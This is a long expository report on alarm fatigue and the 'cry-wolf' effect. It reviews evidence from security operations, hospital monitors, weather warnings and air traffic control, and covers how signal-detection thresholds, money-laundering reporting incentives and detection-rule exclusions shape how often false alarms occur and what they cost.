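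Participants with more false alerts spent longer on each one (about 21 seconds, compared with 16 in the other group) instead of giving up. One of them reported escalating many doubtful alerts "so that a threat would not go unnoticed."

The experiment does not settle whether participants missed more threats. The difference between 78% and 69% was not statistically significant, but with only seven real alerts, a single mistake lowered a participant's score by 14 percentage points, so the experiment could easily have failed to detect a moderate decline. It was also a weak test of distrust. It lasted less than an hour, and nobody told participants which alerts had been false, so they had little chance to lose trust in the system. An analyst who has closed the same useless alert every day for a year might behave differently.

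### Nurses and bedside monitors

Hospitals offer better evidence about long exposure. Bedside monitors track heart rhythm, breathing and blood oxygen, and most of their alarms need no action. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers all 2.56 million monitor alarms for 461 intensive care patients in San Francisco in March 2013. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but there were still an average of 187 audible alarms per bed each day, or about one every eight minutes. Nurse scientists reviewed 12,671 alarms that signaled an abnormal heart rhythm and judged 88.8% of them false. Of 168 alarms that correctly reported a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

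In *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (2015), Bonafide and colleagues filmed 210 hours of 36 nurses caring for 40 patients at a children's hospital. They timed how long a nurse outside the room took to come and look after an alarm that might have been critical, and compared this with the number of alarms needing no action that the same patient had set off in the previous two hours.

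| Alarms needing no action, previous two hours | Intensive care: minutes until half answered | Intensive care: minutes until 90% answered | Ward: minutes until half answered | Ward: minutes until 90% answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 | 18.6 | 9.8 | 25.0 |
| 30–79 | 6.3 | 22.5 | 11.6 | 44.6 |
| 80 or more | 16.0 | 32.0 | 8.3 | 63.8 |

In intensive care, the typical response became ten times slower. On the ward, the typical response was slightly faster after 80 or more alarms than after fewer than 30, but nurses left one in ten alarms unanswered for over an hour. In a statistical model that combined all the response times, the increase was about threefold in intensive care and twofold on the ward.

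This could be the cry-wolf effect, but the researchers could not adjust for workload or for how sick each patient was. The nurses may also have been right to wait. Only 1% of the ward's alarms required action, and a nurse who had checked on a restless baby several times had good reason to think the next alarm was harmless too.

A larger study by the same group casts doubt on the link. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* describes 551 hours of video of 38 nurses and 100 children, in which only 50 of 11,745 alarms needed action. The average response took 10.4 minutes. The published paper found no association between response time and recent exposure to alarms needing no action. Nurses took just over a minute to answer alarms for a lethal heart rhythm, and responded about twice as fast to a patient who had already needed help after an alarm. Response times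 also grew by about 15% with each hour of a shift, which seems more likely to reflect tiredness than distrust of the alarms.

In Swedish emergency departments, staff response also depended on the kind of alarm. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, analyzed 396,011 alarms from three hospitals. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm the most serious alarms and 132 seconds for less serious ones. The fitted trends suggest that an increase from 100 to 350 alarms an hour would add about two seconds to the response for the most serious alarms and 52 seconds for the others.

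The Swedish data have a serious weakness, because someone can confirm an alarm by pressing a button and still not help the patient. The researchers also couldn't tell which alarms were false. In interviews, one nurse compared the situation to the boy who cried wolf. A physician described a different problem, that everyone leaves the beeping to someone else.

Deaths are the most serious evidence, but it is often unclear why no one responded. In a case that became public in 2010, a patient died after several low heart rate alarms that no one on the unit recalled hearing. Drew and colleagues quote federal investigators who blamed alarm fatigue. But if the staff didn't notice the sound, they had stopped paying attention to it, which is different from hearing an alarm and disbelieving it. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* cites a US Food and Drug Administration count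 of 566 alarm-related deaths. That count could also include cases where the monitor never sounded or someone had switched it off, so it doesn't show how many people died because staff distrusted an alarm.

Recent reviews rely heavily on nurses' self-reports. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, a 2025 review, lists mistrust, delayed responses and the disabling of alarms among the reported consequences. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (2026) focuses on stress, anxiety and lost sleep. *Alarm Fatigue and Missed Nursing Care Among Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Nurses* (2026), a survey of 175 nurses, found only a weak association between alarm fatigue and reasons for missing care. Alarms clearly wear many nurses down, but it is much less certain how often this harms patients.

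### Tornado and flood warnings

About three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms, so they are a natural case for studying public distrust. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) used a statistical model to compare tornadoes that struck between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm records. Expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher, and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher, when an area's false-alarm ratio (the share of warnings that were false) was one standard deviation higher.

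This is the strongest field evidence that false alarms lead to deaths, because it measures the harm directly. But the economists did not observe what people believed or did. Areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways the model did not fully account for, such as how easily residents can reach a solid building.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that neither the actual false-alarm ratio in a person's county nor the number of warnings issued there predicted whether that person took protective action. People's estimates of the ratio were also unrelated to the real one, and they generally overestimated the warnings' accuracy. A high false-alarm ratio is unlikely to make people trust warnings less if they don't know about it.

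Oddly, survey respondents who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter, and so were those who thought warnings were accurate. Perhaps both groups paid more attention to the weather. Answers about sheltering are also less reliable than casualty records, since people may describe what they think they should do.

Both studies could be right if false alarms affect the public indirectly. Local officials and broadcasters follow warnings closely, and after a run of false alarms they might pass warnings on with less urgency. Neither study tested this. Alternatively, counties within one region may differ too little in their false-alarm ratios for a survey to find an effect.

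A flood-warning study summarized by PreventionWeb found no relation between the actual false-alarm ratio and what people thought it was. But people who thought warnings were often wrong were less likely to evacuate. This supports the idea that people's beliefs about warnings affect whether they respond, although those who stayed home might have called the warnings inaccurate afterward to justify their choice.

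People in the same town can respond differently to repeated false alarms. In Carnation, Washington, a siren meant to warn of a dam failure has repeatedly sounded by mistake. One resident told Nautilus that at the next alarm she would probably panic but then wait to find out whether it was real, because she no longer trusts the siren. Another resident drove to an evacuation site each time. Waiting for confirmation could be fatal for people downstream of a broken dam, though it may be sensible when a forecast gives hours of notice.

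### Air traffic control

Air traffic controllers get an automatic conflict alert when two aircraft appear likely to come too close together. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 of these alerts, of which 47% were false. They found no sign of a cry-wolf effect. Controllers at centers with more false alerts did not ignore more true ones or react to them later, and aircraft there did not lose safe separation more often. Controllers had often acted before the alert came.

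This is good evidence that skilled people can work with many false alarms. But about half of these alerts were real, well above the 39% at which Getty's participants still responded quickly. It is weak evidence about systems in which one alarm in 50, or one in 1,000, is real.

Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts at centers handling high-altitude traffic were nuisances, as were 91% of warnings that an aircraft was flying too low. Their estimates relied partly on whether and when controllers responded, so a real alert that a distrustful controller ignored could count as a nuisance. This makes the figures unsuitable for testing the cry-wolf effect.

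*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts classified 313 of 315 conflict alerts as false at a West African center over 11 months. Systems with so few true alerts are the most likely to produce a cry-wolf effect, but they also provide the least data for measuring it. Two true alerts in 11 months are far too few to tell whether controllers have become slower to respond to them. BioWatch has the same problem to a greater degree.

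### Why do the results differ?

Whether people can check an alarm explains more of the pattern than anything else. Controllers can look at the radar screen, and the effect shrank when Manzey and colleagues gave participants a similar way to check. In *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events* (2018), nurses used a smartwatch that let them check alarms at a glance but did not make the alarms more accurate. They reached patients who needed help in a median of 3.3 minutes, compared with 8.1 without the watch, and responded to harmless alarms more than twice as fast.

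Checking an alarm quickly depends on having time and the right information. Security analysts often lack both, and BioWatch officials need hours to call hospitals and collect more samples. Both groups can investigate an alarm without trusting it, but they can't do so quickly.

Whether people keep responding also depends on whether they see the consequences of real threats. A controller who ignores a true alert may see two aircraft converge within minutes, and nurses respond faster to a patient who has already needed rescue. But a security analyst who wrongly closes an alert may never find out. Such an analyst sees many false alarms and few reminders that some alerts are real, so real threats seem rarer than they are.

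The burden of responding probably matters too, although the evidence is less direct. Looking through a patient's window takes seconds, while evacuating a town disrupts everyone in it. People can therefore keep answering unreliable alarms when the first step is easy, but they will reasonably demand more precision as the response becomes more disruptive.

Describing the risk in a warning can also reduce the effect of false alarms on whether people respond. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes experiments by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn in which people trusted and followed winter weather warnings more when they included a probability. A forecast of a 30% risk doesn't look wrong if nothing happens. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms* (2026) similarly recommends that volcano alerts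 describe a raised risk instead of predicting an eruption.

Explaining a false alarm afterward may also help. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) says that openness can reduce skepticism after a false alarm. In the flood study, distrust had less influence on people who felt positively about false alarms, perhaps because they saw them as practice. But the researchers did not assign these attitudes at random, so people who felt positively may already have been more willing to evacuate. The evidence is stronger for stating a probability with the warning than for explaining a false alarm later.

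### Missing threats without any false alarms

People also miss real threats for reasons other than distrust. In a 1948 experiment, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move around a dial in small steps for two hours and report the occasional double step. They missed about one in six in the first half hour and about one in four after that. The experiment used no alarms, so false alarms could not have caused the decline. The volunteers' attention declined because they had to keep watching for something that seldom happened.

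People can also miss targets simply because targets are rare, even in a short search. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered images similar to baggage scans. When half the images contained a tool, searchers missed 7% of the tools, but when only 1% did, they missed 30%. People who rarely find anything tend to stop looking sooner and become quicker to answer that nothing is there.

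The rare-target effect probably occurs in security work. Layman and Roden describe a 2018 experiment by Sawyer and Hancock in which people became worse at spotting malicious emails as these became rarer, though the effect was clear only when 99% of emails were harmless. They also cite an experiment by Dutt and colleagues in which one group practiced on alerts that were 52% real and another on alerts that were 12% real. When both groups took the same test, the 52% group caught more threats and raised fewer false alarms. The 12% group may have seen too few real attacks to learn what one looked like.

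The rare-target effect also suggests that Moosmann and colleagues' test understated how often analysts dismiss real threats, because real threats were so common in it. Participants dismissed one in six, and analysts on an ordinary shift could dismiss a larger share even if they trusted the detector completely.

The effects of false alarms and of rare threats are hard to separate in triage, because every extra false alarm makes real threats rarer among the alerts an analyst opens. Removing false alarms should help with both, but other remedies are narrower. Telling analysts that a detector has improved might restore their trust, but it would not help them recognize an attack. Shorter watches help with fading attention but not with distrust of the alarms. A center could distinguish these causes by asking analysts how likely they think an alert is to be real, comparing their results early and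 late in a shift, and testing them with known attacks.

### How well does each premise hold up?

There is strong evidence that people believe alarms less after they repeatedly see false ones and learn that they were false. Security analysts and BioWatch officials are much more like these people than like the general public, many of whom do not know how often warnings have been wrong. The evidence that false alarms lower the public's belief is weak.

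There is also strong evidence that when people cannot check an alarm, they respond less if they believe it less. When they can check quickly, the evidence for this effect is weak, and the air traffic study suggests the opposite. Most threat detection falls between these cases because people can investigate, but only slowly. Some loss of response is therefore likely, but no study supports a precise estimate of its size when 2% or fewer of alarms are real.

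The claim that a weaker response causes serious harm has the least support. Simmons and Sutter provide the best evidence for it, but they did not measure response, and a few well-documented deaths don't show how common such cases are. Ignoring an alarm can be disastrous when a prompt response is the only way to stop an attack, but it does little damage when a response would not have prevented anything. *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* (2025), a randomized trial, tested alarms that sound when a patient at risk of falling gets up. Wards that had used these alarms heavily and then cut back did no worse, within the margin the researchers had set, than wards that carried on as usual.

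## Setting a threshold when false alarms cost trust

The best threshold for a detector depends on how likely the threat is and how much harm a missed threat or a false alarm does. For a rare catastrophe, the standard formula based on these factors can justify thousands of false alarms for every real event. But the formula assumes that someone acts on every alarm. If false alarms make people stop responding, a stricter threshold can protect more people even though it detects fewer threats.

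### Overlapping evidence

The formula comes from signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar. David Green and John Swets applied the theory to human perception in *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966). *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) explains it with a test for glaucoma, a disease that usually raises the pressure in the eye. In the paper's example, pressure readings range from 0 to 40 in healthy eyes and from 10 to 50 in diseased eyes. A reading of 45 must come from a diseased eye, but a reading of 25 could come from either.

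At a threshold of 30, the test would flag some healthy eyes and miss some diseased ones. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at each possible threshold. A useless detector produces a diagonal line, and a better one produces a curve that bows toward the corner where the detector would catch every threat without a false alarm.

Lowering a detector's threshold catches more threats but also raises more false alarms, while better evidence lets it catch more threats at the same false alarm rate. Swets and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who orders more tests whenever the chance of breast cancer exceeds 5%. At that threshold, the radiologist finds 80 of every 100 cancers and flags 20 of every 100 healthy women. Lowering the threshold to 2% finds 95 of every 100 cancers but flags 50 of every 100 healthy women.

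One measure of accuracy, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centers of the two distributions in standard deviations. *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory* (Scurich, John and Burns, 2022) lists published values for common tests. Most are between 1 and 2, including about 1 for tornado forecasts and 2 for a prostate cancer test, and values of 3 or more are rare. With a d′ of 2 and a threshold halfway between the centers, a detector misses about 16% of threats and raises false alarms on about 16% of harmless cases.

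### The formula for the best threshold

The formula measures evidence by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the threat were present than if it were absent. In the glaucoma illustration, the ratio is about 2 at a reading of 30 and about one-half at a reading of 20. The detector should raise an alarm when:

likelihood ratio > [(1 − p) ÷ p] × [cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss]

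Here p is the base rate, and the cost of a miss is the harm that a response would have prevented, minus the cost of responding. The formula follows from the odds form of Bayes' rule. An alarm avoids the cost of a miss if the threat is real and incurs the cost of a false alarm if it is not, so it is worth raising when the odds of a threat exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss.

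*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) calculates a warning threshold for Aesop's fable. Each cry costs six villagers an hour's work at $10 an hour, or $60 in total, while a wolf would kill three sheep worth $600 in total. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%. Up to nine in ten of his cries could be false even if he estimated every chance correctly.

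*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) applies the same reasoning to security operations centers. If missing an attack is ten times as bad as raising a false alarm, analysts should escalate any alert with at least a 9% chance of being real. In a simulation on recorded network traffic, this threshold led to far lower losses than thresholds of 50% or 70%. But the researchers scored the thresholds with the same ten-to-one weighting used to derive the 9%, which strongly favored the 9% threshold. No analysts took part, so the simulation could not show whether people would keep reading alerts that were nearly always false.

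### The case for tolerating false alarms

Suppose a city faces one attack a century, or a chance of about 1 in 36,500 on any day. A false alarm costs $1 million, and acting on a real alarm prevents $100 billion of harm. The right side of the formula is then 36,500 ÷ 100,000, or about 0.37. The city should raise an alarm even when the evidence points slightly against an attack, because the possible loss is so large.

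The table shows what this would mean for a detector with a d′ of 2 and bell-shaped distributions, if people acted on every alarm.

| Setting | False alarms a year | Chance of detecting the attack | Cost of false alarms per century | Expected harm prevented per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The formula's threshold | 113 | 93% | $11 billion | $93 billion |
| Stricter | 12 | 56% | $1.2 billion | $56 billion |
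| Strictest | 1 | 22% | $0.1 billion | $22 billion |

The formula's threshold produces about 11,300 false alarms for one attack, yet its benefits far outweigh the burden of those alarms. This is the best argument for tolerating false alarms, because it shows that a detector can be worthwhile even with very low precision.

Real proposals can have even lower precision. Swets and colleagues describe a detector for plastic explosives in luggage that would have caught 95% of bombs and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless bags, with an estimated 5 million false alarms for each bomb found. If searching a bag cost $10, finding one bomb would cost $50 million, which could be less than the harm from blowing up a full airliner.

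A more accurate detector makes the threshold much easier to choose. The example detector from the first section, which catches 99% of threats and flags 0.1% of harmless cases, has a d′ of about 5.4. With the same costs and attack rate, it would raise only about two false alarms a year at its best threshold and miss almost no threats.

### When people ignore some alarms

A detected threat still does harm if nobody acts on the alarm. The share of threats that the system protects against is therefore the detection rate multiplied by the share of real alarms that people act on.

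Suppose that a sensitive setting detects 95% of threats, but people act on only 40% of its alarms because so many are false. It then protects against 38% of threats. A stricter setting that detects 70% of threats and gets a response to 80% of its alarms protects against 56%. To match that, people would have to act on about 59% of the sensitive setting's alarms (56 ÷ 95). Even then, the sensitive setting would waste more effort because it raises more false alarms.

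This calculation changes the result for the city. Its low threshold detects about four times as many attacks as the strictest one, so it protects better unless officials' response rate falls below about a quarter of what it would be at the strictest setting. The rate could easily fall that far with 113 false alarms a year, each requiring a $1 million response. If officials matched their response rate to the alarms' precision, as most participants did in the experiment by Bliss and colleagues, they would act on about one alarm in 12,000.

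People who can check alarms quickly, such as air traffic controllers, may still respond to most real alarms even if they ignore many false ones. In that case, a low threshold reduces their protection only slightly.

Aviation has also had systems with too many false alarms. According to Swets and colleagues, officials asked whether pilots would keep responding quickly to cockpit warnings if only one in 20 were true. The Federal Aviation Administration once ordered collision-warning devices on airliners shut down because they badly distracted pilots and controllers. Yet buyers of cockpit warning systems still commonly required a high detection rate without limiting false alarms.

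### Warnings that people remember

Paté-Cornell (1986), in *Warning Systems in Risk Management*, developed a method for choosing a threshold when people remember earlier false alerts. It combines three parts:

1. A signal model describes how the danger develops and when the warning will sound. With a fire, for example, smoke builds up over time, and a more sensitive alarm sounds earlier but also reacts to more harmless smoke.
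2. A response model estimates how many people will act, given the true and false alerts they remember.
3. A consequence model estimates how much harm people can prevent in the time they have left.

The method then looks for the threshold with the greatest overall benefit. A lower threshold gives people more time but makes them less likely to use it. These invented figures for a fire alarm show how the best setting can fall in the middle:

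| Setting | Warning time | People who respond | Responders who escape | People protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 10 minutes | 50% | 95% | 48% |
| Middle | 5 minutes | 80% | 85% | 68% |
| Strict | 2 minutes | 95% | 40% | 38% |

Warning time matters a great deal for a slow system like BioWatch, where a stricter threshold might mean waiting for a second day's sample. By then, treatment would be less useful. Warning time matters less for a detector whose alarm can trigger an automatic block within seconds.

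The standard formula can also include lost trust as part of the cost of a false alarm. Suppose that each false alarm in the city lowers the response rate by a tenth of a percentage point for a year. With a 1% chance of an attack in that year and $100 billion of harm at stake, the lost response costs nearly $1 million on average. That almost doubles the cost of a false alarm and the likelihood ratio needed to raise an alarm. A drop in response too small for most experiments to detect could therefore change the best threshold substantially.

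Nobody has measured this drop for a standing threat detection system. The laboratory evidence supports Paté-Cornell's assumption that people remember false alarms and respond less, but studies of nurses and of the public conflict. These conflicts don't refute the method, since it can use any response model, but two analysts using it with different response models could recommend very different thresholds.

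In a later paper, *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, Paté-Cornell points out that misses also reduce trust. A threshold strict enough to prevent every false alarm could therefore lower the response rate after its first serious miss. She also warns that people may switch off an alarm that is too sensitive. This happened on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, where an explosion killed 11 workers in 2010. According to *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee, 2026), the rig's general safety alarm was off so that false alarms wouldn't wake people at 3 a.m., which may have raised the death toll.

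### Forecast users who tolerate few false alarms

In Roulston and Smith's model, a forecaster estimates the chance of severe weather each day and issues a warning when that chance passes a threshold. Protection has a fixed cost, and an unprotected user suffers a larger loss if severe weather comes. If everyone obeyed every warning, the best threshold would be the cost of protection divided by the loss.

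If some users ignore warnings but the share who comply stays fixed, the best threshold is the same as if everyone complied. Each warning does less good, but it also causes less disruption, so there is no reason to issue fewer. The threshold should rise only if fewer false alarms would make more people comply.

Roulston and Smith then assume that the share of users who act on a warning equals the threshold, so 30% act when warnings are issued at a 30% chance or above. They also assume that every forecast probability from 0 to 100% is equally common. If protection is very cheap, the old rule would issue a warning at almost any chance of a storm, and almost nobody would act on it. The best threshold in the new model is about 58%, close to the 60% that the UK Met Office used for its early warnings of severe weather, although that match doesn't show that British users behave as the model assumes.

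The best threshold depends heavily on how people are assumed to respond to false alarms. The table keeps the other assumptions the same and treats the cost of protection as negligible. Its second row uses a milder version of the model, in which compliance falls slowly as the threshold drops. The third row uses the matching behavior from Bliss's experiment.

| How users respond | Best threshold | Storms for which users are protected |
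|---|---|---|
| Everyone always complies | Near 0% | Nearly 100% |
| Compliance falls slowly, from 79% at a 30% threshold to 40% at a 1% threshold | 30% | 72% |
| Compliance equals the share of warnings that are correct | 33% | 59% |
| Compliance equals the threshold | 58% | 38% |

Raising the threshold sometimes reduces total costs substantially. In the milder version, where the loss is 100 times the cost of protection, raising it from 1% to 30% cuts them by more than half.

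But Roulston and Smith find that the best threshold cuts costs by less than 5% when confident forecasts are rare and users are very intolerant of false alarms, the conditions most like those of a standing threat detection system. Such users act only on warnings that are almost certain, which the forecaster can almost never give. The model therefore gives little reason to think that a stricter threshold alone can make a weak detector of rare events useful. Better evidence or a quick way to check an alarm would help more.

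Roulston and Smith assumed their compliance curves rather than fitting them to behavior. They describe the real relationship as "poorly understood" and note that people may copy their neighbors or react mainly to recent false alarms. In a survey by Lim and colleagues, people's reported responses to tornado warnings had no relation to the local false-alarm ratio, which suggests that the curve may be nearly flat for some of the public. If so, the old rule would still give the right threshold.

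One solution is to publish the probability and let each user choose a threshold. A hospital that can protect itself cheaply might act at 5%, while a factory that would have to stop production might wait for 50%. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game*, cite research in which people made better decisions with probabilities than with a single best guess, though their decisions were still not optimal. This works well for weather because forecasters can check their probabilities against thousands of past days, but an official who announces a 5% chance of a biological attack has no such record.

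A system can also have several thresholds, each for a different action. Swets and colleagues suggest this for diagnoses where doctors can choose between mild and drastic steps. BioWatch officials could likewise respond to weak evidence by collecting more samples, and hand out drugs only when the evidence is strong. False alarms at the lowest level would do little harm, and people would see fewer false alarms at the level where trust matters most.

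### Banks that report too much

False alarms can make a warning system useless even if nobody becomes tired or distrustful. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts 2006; journal version 2011) shows how this can happen when banks report possible money laundering. US banks have had to file suspicious activity reports since 1996. The government can fine a bank for failing to report a transaction that turns out to be criminal (AmSouth Bank paid $50 million), but not for reporting an innocent one.

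The model follows a single transaction:

1. The bank decides whether to pay for monitoring, which gives it an imperfect sign of whether the transaction is suspicious.
2. It decides whether to file a report, which also costs money.
3. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, and decides how hard to investigate.
4. If the government proves money laundering and the bank did not report it, the bank pays a fine.

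With very low fines, the bank doesn't monitor transactions. With moderate fines, it monitors them and reports only suspicious ones, so the government knows which ones to investigate. With very high fines, it reports everything. The government then learns no more than it would from a bank that reported nothing, and the money spent on monitoring and paperwork is wasted.

A large enough fine for failing to report crimes can lead a bank to report even transactions it believes are innocent. Suppose that one in 10,000 of those transactions is actually criminal, and that the government would catch 10% of the criminal ones without a report. If the fine is $5 million, not reporting costs the bank an average of $50 per transaction. If a report costs $100 to file, the bank doesn't file one. If the fine is $25 million, not reporting costs an average of $250, so the bank reports every transaction.

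If the government investigated three times as hard, even the $5 million fine would cost the bank an average of $150 per transaction, and the bank would report everything. Takáts therefore argues that fines should fall when money laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will already be investigating harder. He also proposes charging a fee for each report. A $200 fee would raise the cost of filing to $300 and stop the needless reports even under the $25 million fine.

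US figures fit the model, but they are weak evidence for it. Fines rose sharply after 1996. Reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Prosecutions with money laundering as the main charge peaked in 1999. The agency that collects the reports complained that banks were filing them even when they suspected nothing. But prosecutions could also have fallen because investigators had other priorities after the September 11 attacks, or because prosecutors charged the same people with other crimes.

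Better evidence comes from Italy, where Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, compared changes in reporting at inspected banks with changes at other banks. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities then intervened, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Pressure on banks therefore doesn't always dilute their reports. Takáts's model predicts harm only when penalties become excessive, so this result is consistent with it if Italian banks had been reporting too little.

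The model depends heavily on the assumption that a report cannot convey how strong the bank's suspicion is. If banks could attach an honest score to each report, the government could investigate the highest scores first, and extra reports would do less damage. Real reports contain details that help investigators sort them. But a bank that fears a fine has a reason to exaggerate its suspicion, so adding a score might not help for long.

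Security companies that forward doubtful alarms for fear of fines face similar incentives, and their customers then have to work out which alarms are real. Trying to restore the customers' trust would not solve this problem, because they would be right to doubt the alarms.

### When staff can read only so many alerts

The staff of many security operations centers can read only a certain number of alerts a day, and this limit matters more than the consequences of each error. If an alert's score reflects how likely the alert is to be real, staff should read the highest-scoring alerts first and continue until they run out of time. The score of the last alert they read is in effect the threshold.

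In the first section's example, three analysts checked 288 of the 1,020 daily alarms at random and reached five or six of the 20 real threats. If they instead raised the threshold until only 288 alarms remained, the detection rate would fall from 99% to about 97%, assuming bell-shaped distributions, but they would read every alarm and reach 19 or 20 of the threats. They would reach more than three times as many threats without any change in how much they trusted the detector.

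Real scores are unlikely to work this well. A careful intruder tries to look like an ordinary user, so a serious attack may get a low score. An attacker who knows about the limit could also set off hundreds of high-scoring false alarms to push the alarm for the real attack down the list.

Some randomness can make a threshold harder to exploit. Scurich and colleagues report that the US Transportation Security Administration doesn't use a fixed cutoff when it selects passengers for quicker airport screening. Passengers who seem less risky are more likely to be selected, but not guaranteed to be, so a terrorist cannot count on recruiting someone who will get through quickly. A center could similarly read a few low-scoring alerts at random each day, though it would have to leave some higher-scoring ones unread.

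The number of alerts an organization can read also depends partly on how many analysts it chooses to hire. Of the alerts that the three analysts in the example leave unread, the one most likely to be real has about a 1 in 850 chance of being so. If the five minutes an analyst needs to read that alert cost $5, reading it is worthwhile when a missed attack would cost more than about $4,300. An organization that expects larger losses from a missed attack should hire more analysts before it raises the threshold.

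### Unknown costs and base rates

According to Swets and colleagues, commercial weather forecasters have used the standard formula since the 1970s. They know how often it rains, and their clients know what rain costs them. Nobody has comparable figures for a biological attack on a city.

The uncertainty can make the formula's answer almost meaningless. Suppose the city's experts agree only that attacks happen somewhere between once a decade and once in a thousand years, and that a miss would cost between $10 billion and $1 trillion. The likelihood ratio needed for an alarm could be anything from 0.004 to 37. A detector with a d′ of 2 would raise an alarm on about 352 days a year at the lowest ratio, and about one false alarm a year at the highest. The detection rate is uncertain too, because the operators have never seen how their detector responds to a real attack.

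Any threshold implies some view of these numbers, even if no one has estimated them. In the 1970s the US Air Force sent 149 pieces of metal to 17 bases and asked technicians to find the cracked ones. The technicians had no agreed threshold, so each in effect chose one. Swets and colleagues report that some flagged almost no uncracked pieces and others flagged nearly all of them.

Another approach is to fix one error rate in advance. Scurich and colleagues consider a rule that would wrongly give quick screening to only 1% of passengers who are not low-risk. With a d′ of 1, it would send about 90% of low-risk passengers through ordinary screening. Raising the limit from 1% to 10% would reduce that to about 60%. The choice of limit still reflects a judgment about how bad each error is. If the two groups of passengers were equally large, a 1% limit would be best only if wrongly clearing a passenger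 were about six times as bad as a needless ordinary screening, and a 10% limit only if it were about twice as bad.

The formula can be more useful in reverse, to find the cost of a missed attack that a threshold implies. If the city still expects one attack a century but allows at most one false alarm a year, it is acting as if a missed attack would cost only about $1 billion. Officials who think it would cost far more should either lower the threshold or explain what else justifies it, such as evidence that more false alarms would make people stop responding. They can then debate a specific assumption even when nobody knows the true figures.

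### Who gets the blame?

Officials also care about how an error will affect them personally. If an official would lose their job over a missed attack but face no penalty for a false alarm, the threshold that is best for the official is lower than the one that is best for the public. Takáts's banks are in this position, and so is an agency that buys a detector whose alarms other people respond to.

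The people who receive the alarms often have the opposite incentive, which is to wait. A health official who orders a needless evacuation makes an immediately visible mistake, while one who waits for more evidence is usually right. The official may therefore demand much stronger proof than the harm to the public would justify. When one group sets a low threshold and another waits for near certainty, the system produces many false alarms and still gives the public little protection. The sensitive setting, for example, detected 95% of threats but protected against 38%.

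People may choose poor thresholds even when nobody can blame them. Ugarov and colleagues gave 207 participants $25 each, with a chance of losing $20 that they could prevent by paying $5. The participants also said how much they would pay for a warning signal with known error rates. By the researchers' formula, when the chance of a loss is 10%, raising the false-alarm rate by ten percentage points should lower the signal's value by 45 cents. Raising the miss rate by the same amount should lower it by only 15 cents, because there are few losses to miss. When losses were unlikely, participants did not fully adjust for the cost of false alarms, and they seemed not to distinguish the two kinds of error.

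The experiment involved small sums and threats far more common than a biological attack, so it may not predict what a government would buy. But it suggests that buyers may accept too many false alarms through misjudgment, even without fear of blame. A contract that limits both the miss rate and the expected number of false alarms per year would at least make them consider both kinds of error before they buy.

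## Ways to cut false alarms and what each can hide

A stricter threshold removes real detections along with false alarms, so operators look for ways to remove only the false ones. Any such method must classify alarms as real or false, and it discards a real alarm whenever it misclassifies one as false. Staff quickly notice when useless alarms stop, but they may never find out that a real one was discarded, because they were relying on that alarm to learn of the threat.

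### Exclusions

An exclusion is an exception written into a detection rule to stop it from alerting in specified circumstances. For example, upgrades of Microsoft's Defender antivirus delete and recreate some of a computer's scheduled tasks. This set off a rule meant to catch intruders tampering with scheduled tasks, so a maintainer added an exclusion to stop those alerts. Exclusions suit harmless activity that sets off a rule, because they add local knowledge that the detector lacks and leave the rest of the rule working. Deleting the rule would give up the detection, while rewriting it takes longer and may be impossible if the harmless and hostile log records look the same.

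Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, studied what happens to exclusions after they are added, using nine years of edit history from SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules that many organizations copy into their own systems. In 8,234 revisions that changed a rule's logic, maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions ever changed, 481 ended up with more than they started with and 37 with fewer.

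The researchers also estimate that 89.9% of exclusions are still in force after one year and 86.7% after three, and that about half of the removals happen within six months. They suggest exclusions last because people review a rule when it raises an alert, and an exclusion stops the alerts that would have prompted a review. This explanation fits the data, but they did not test it.

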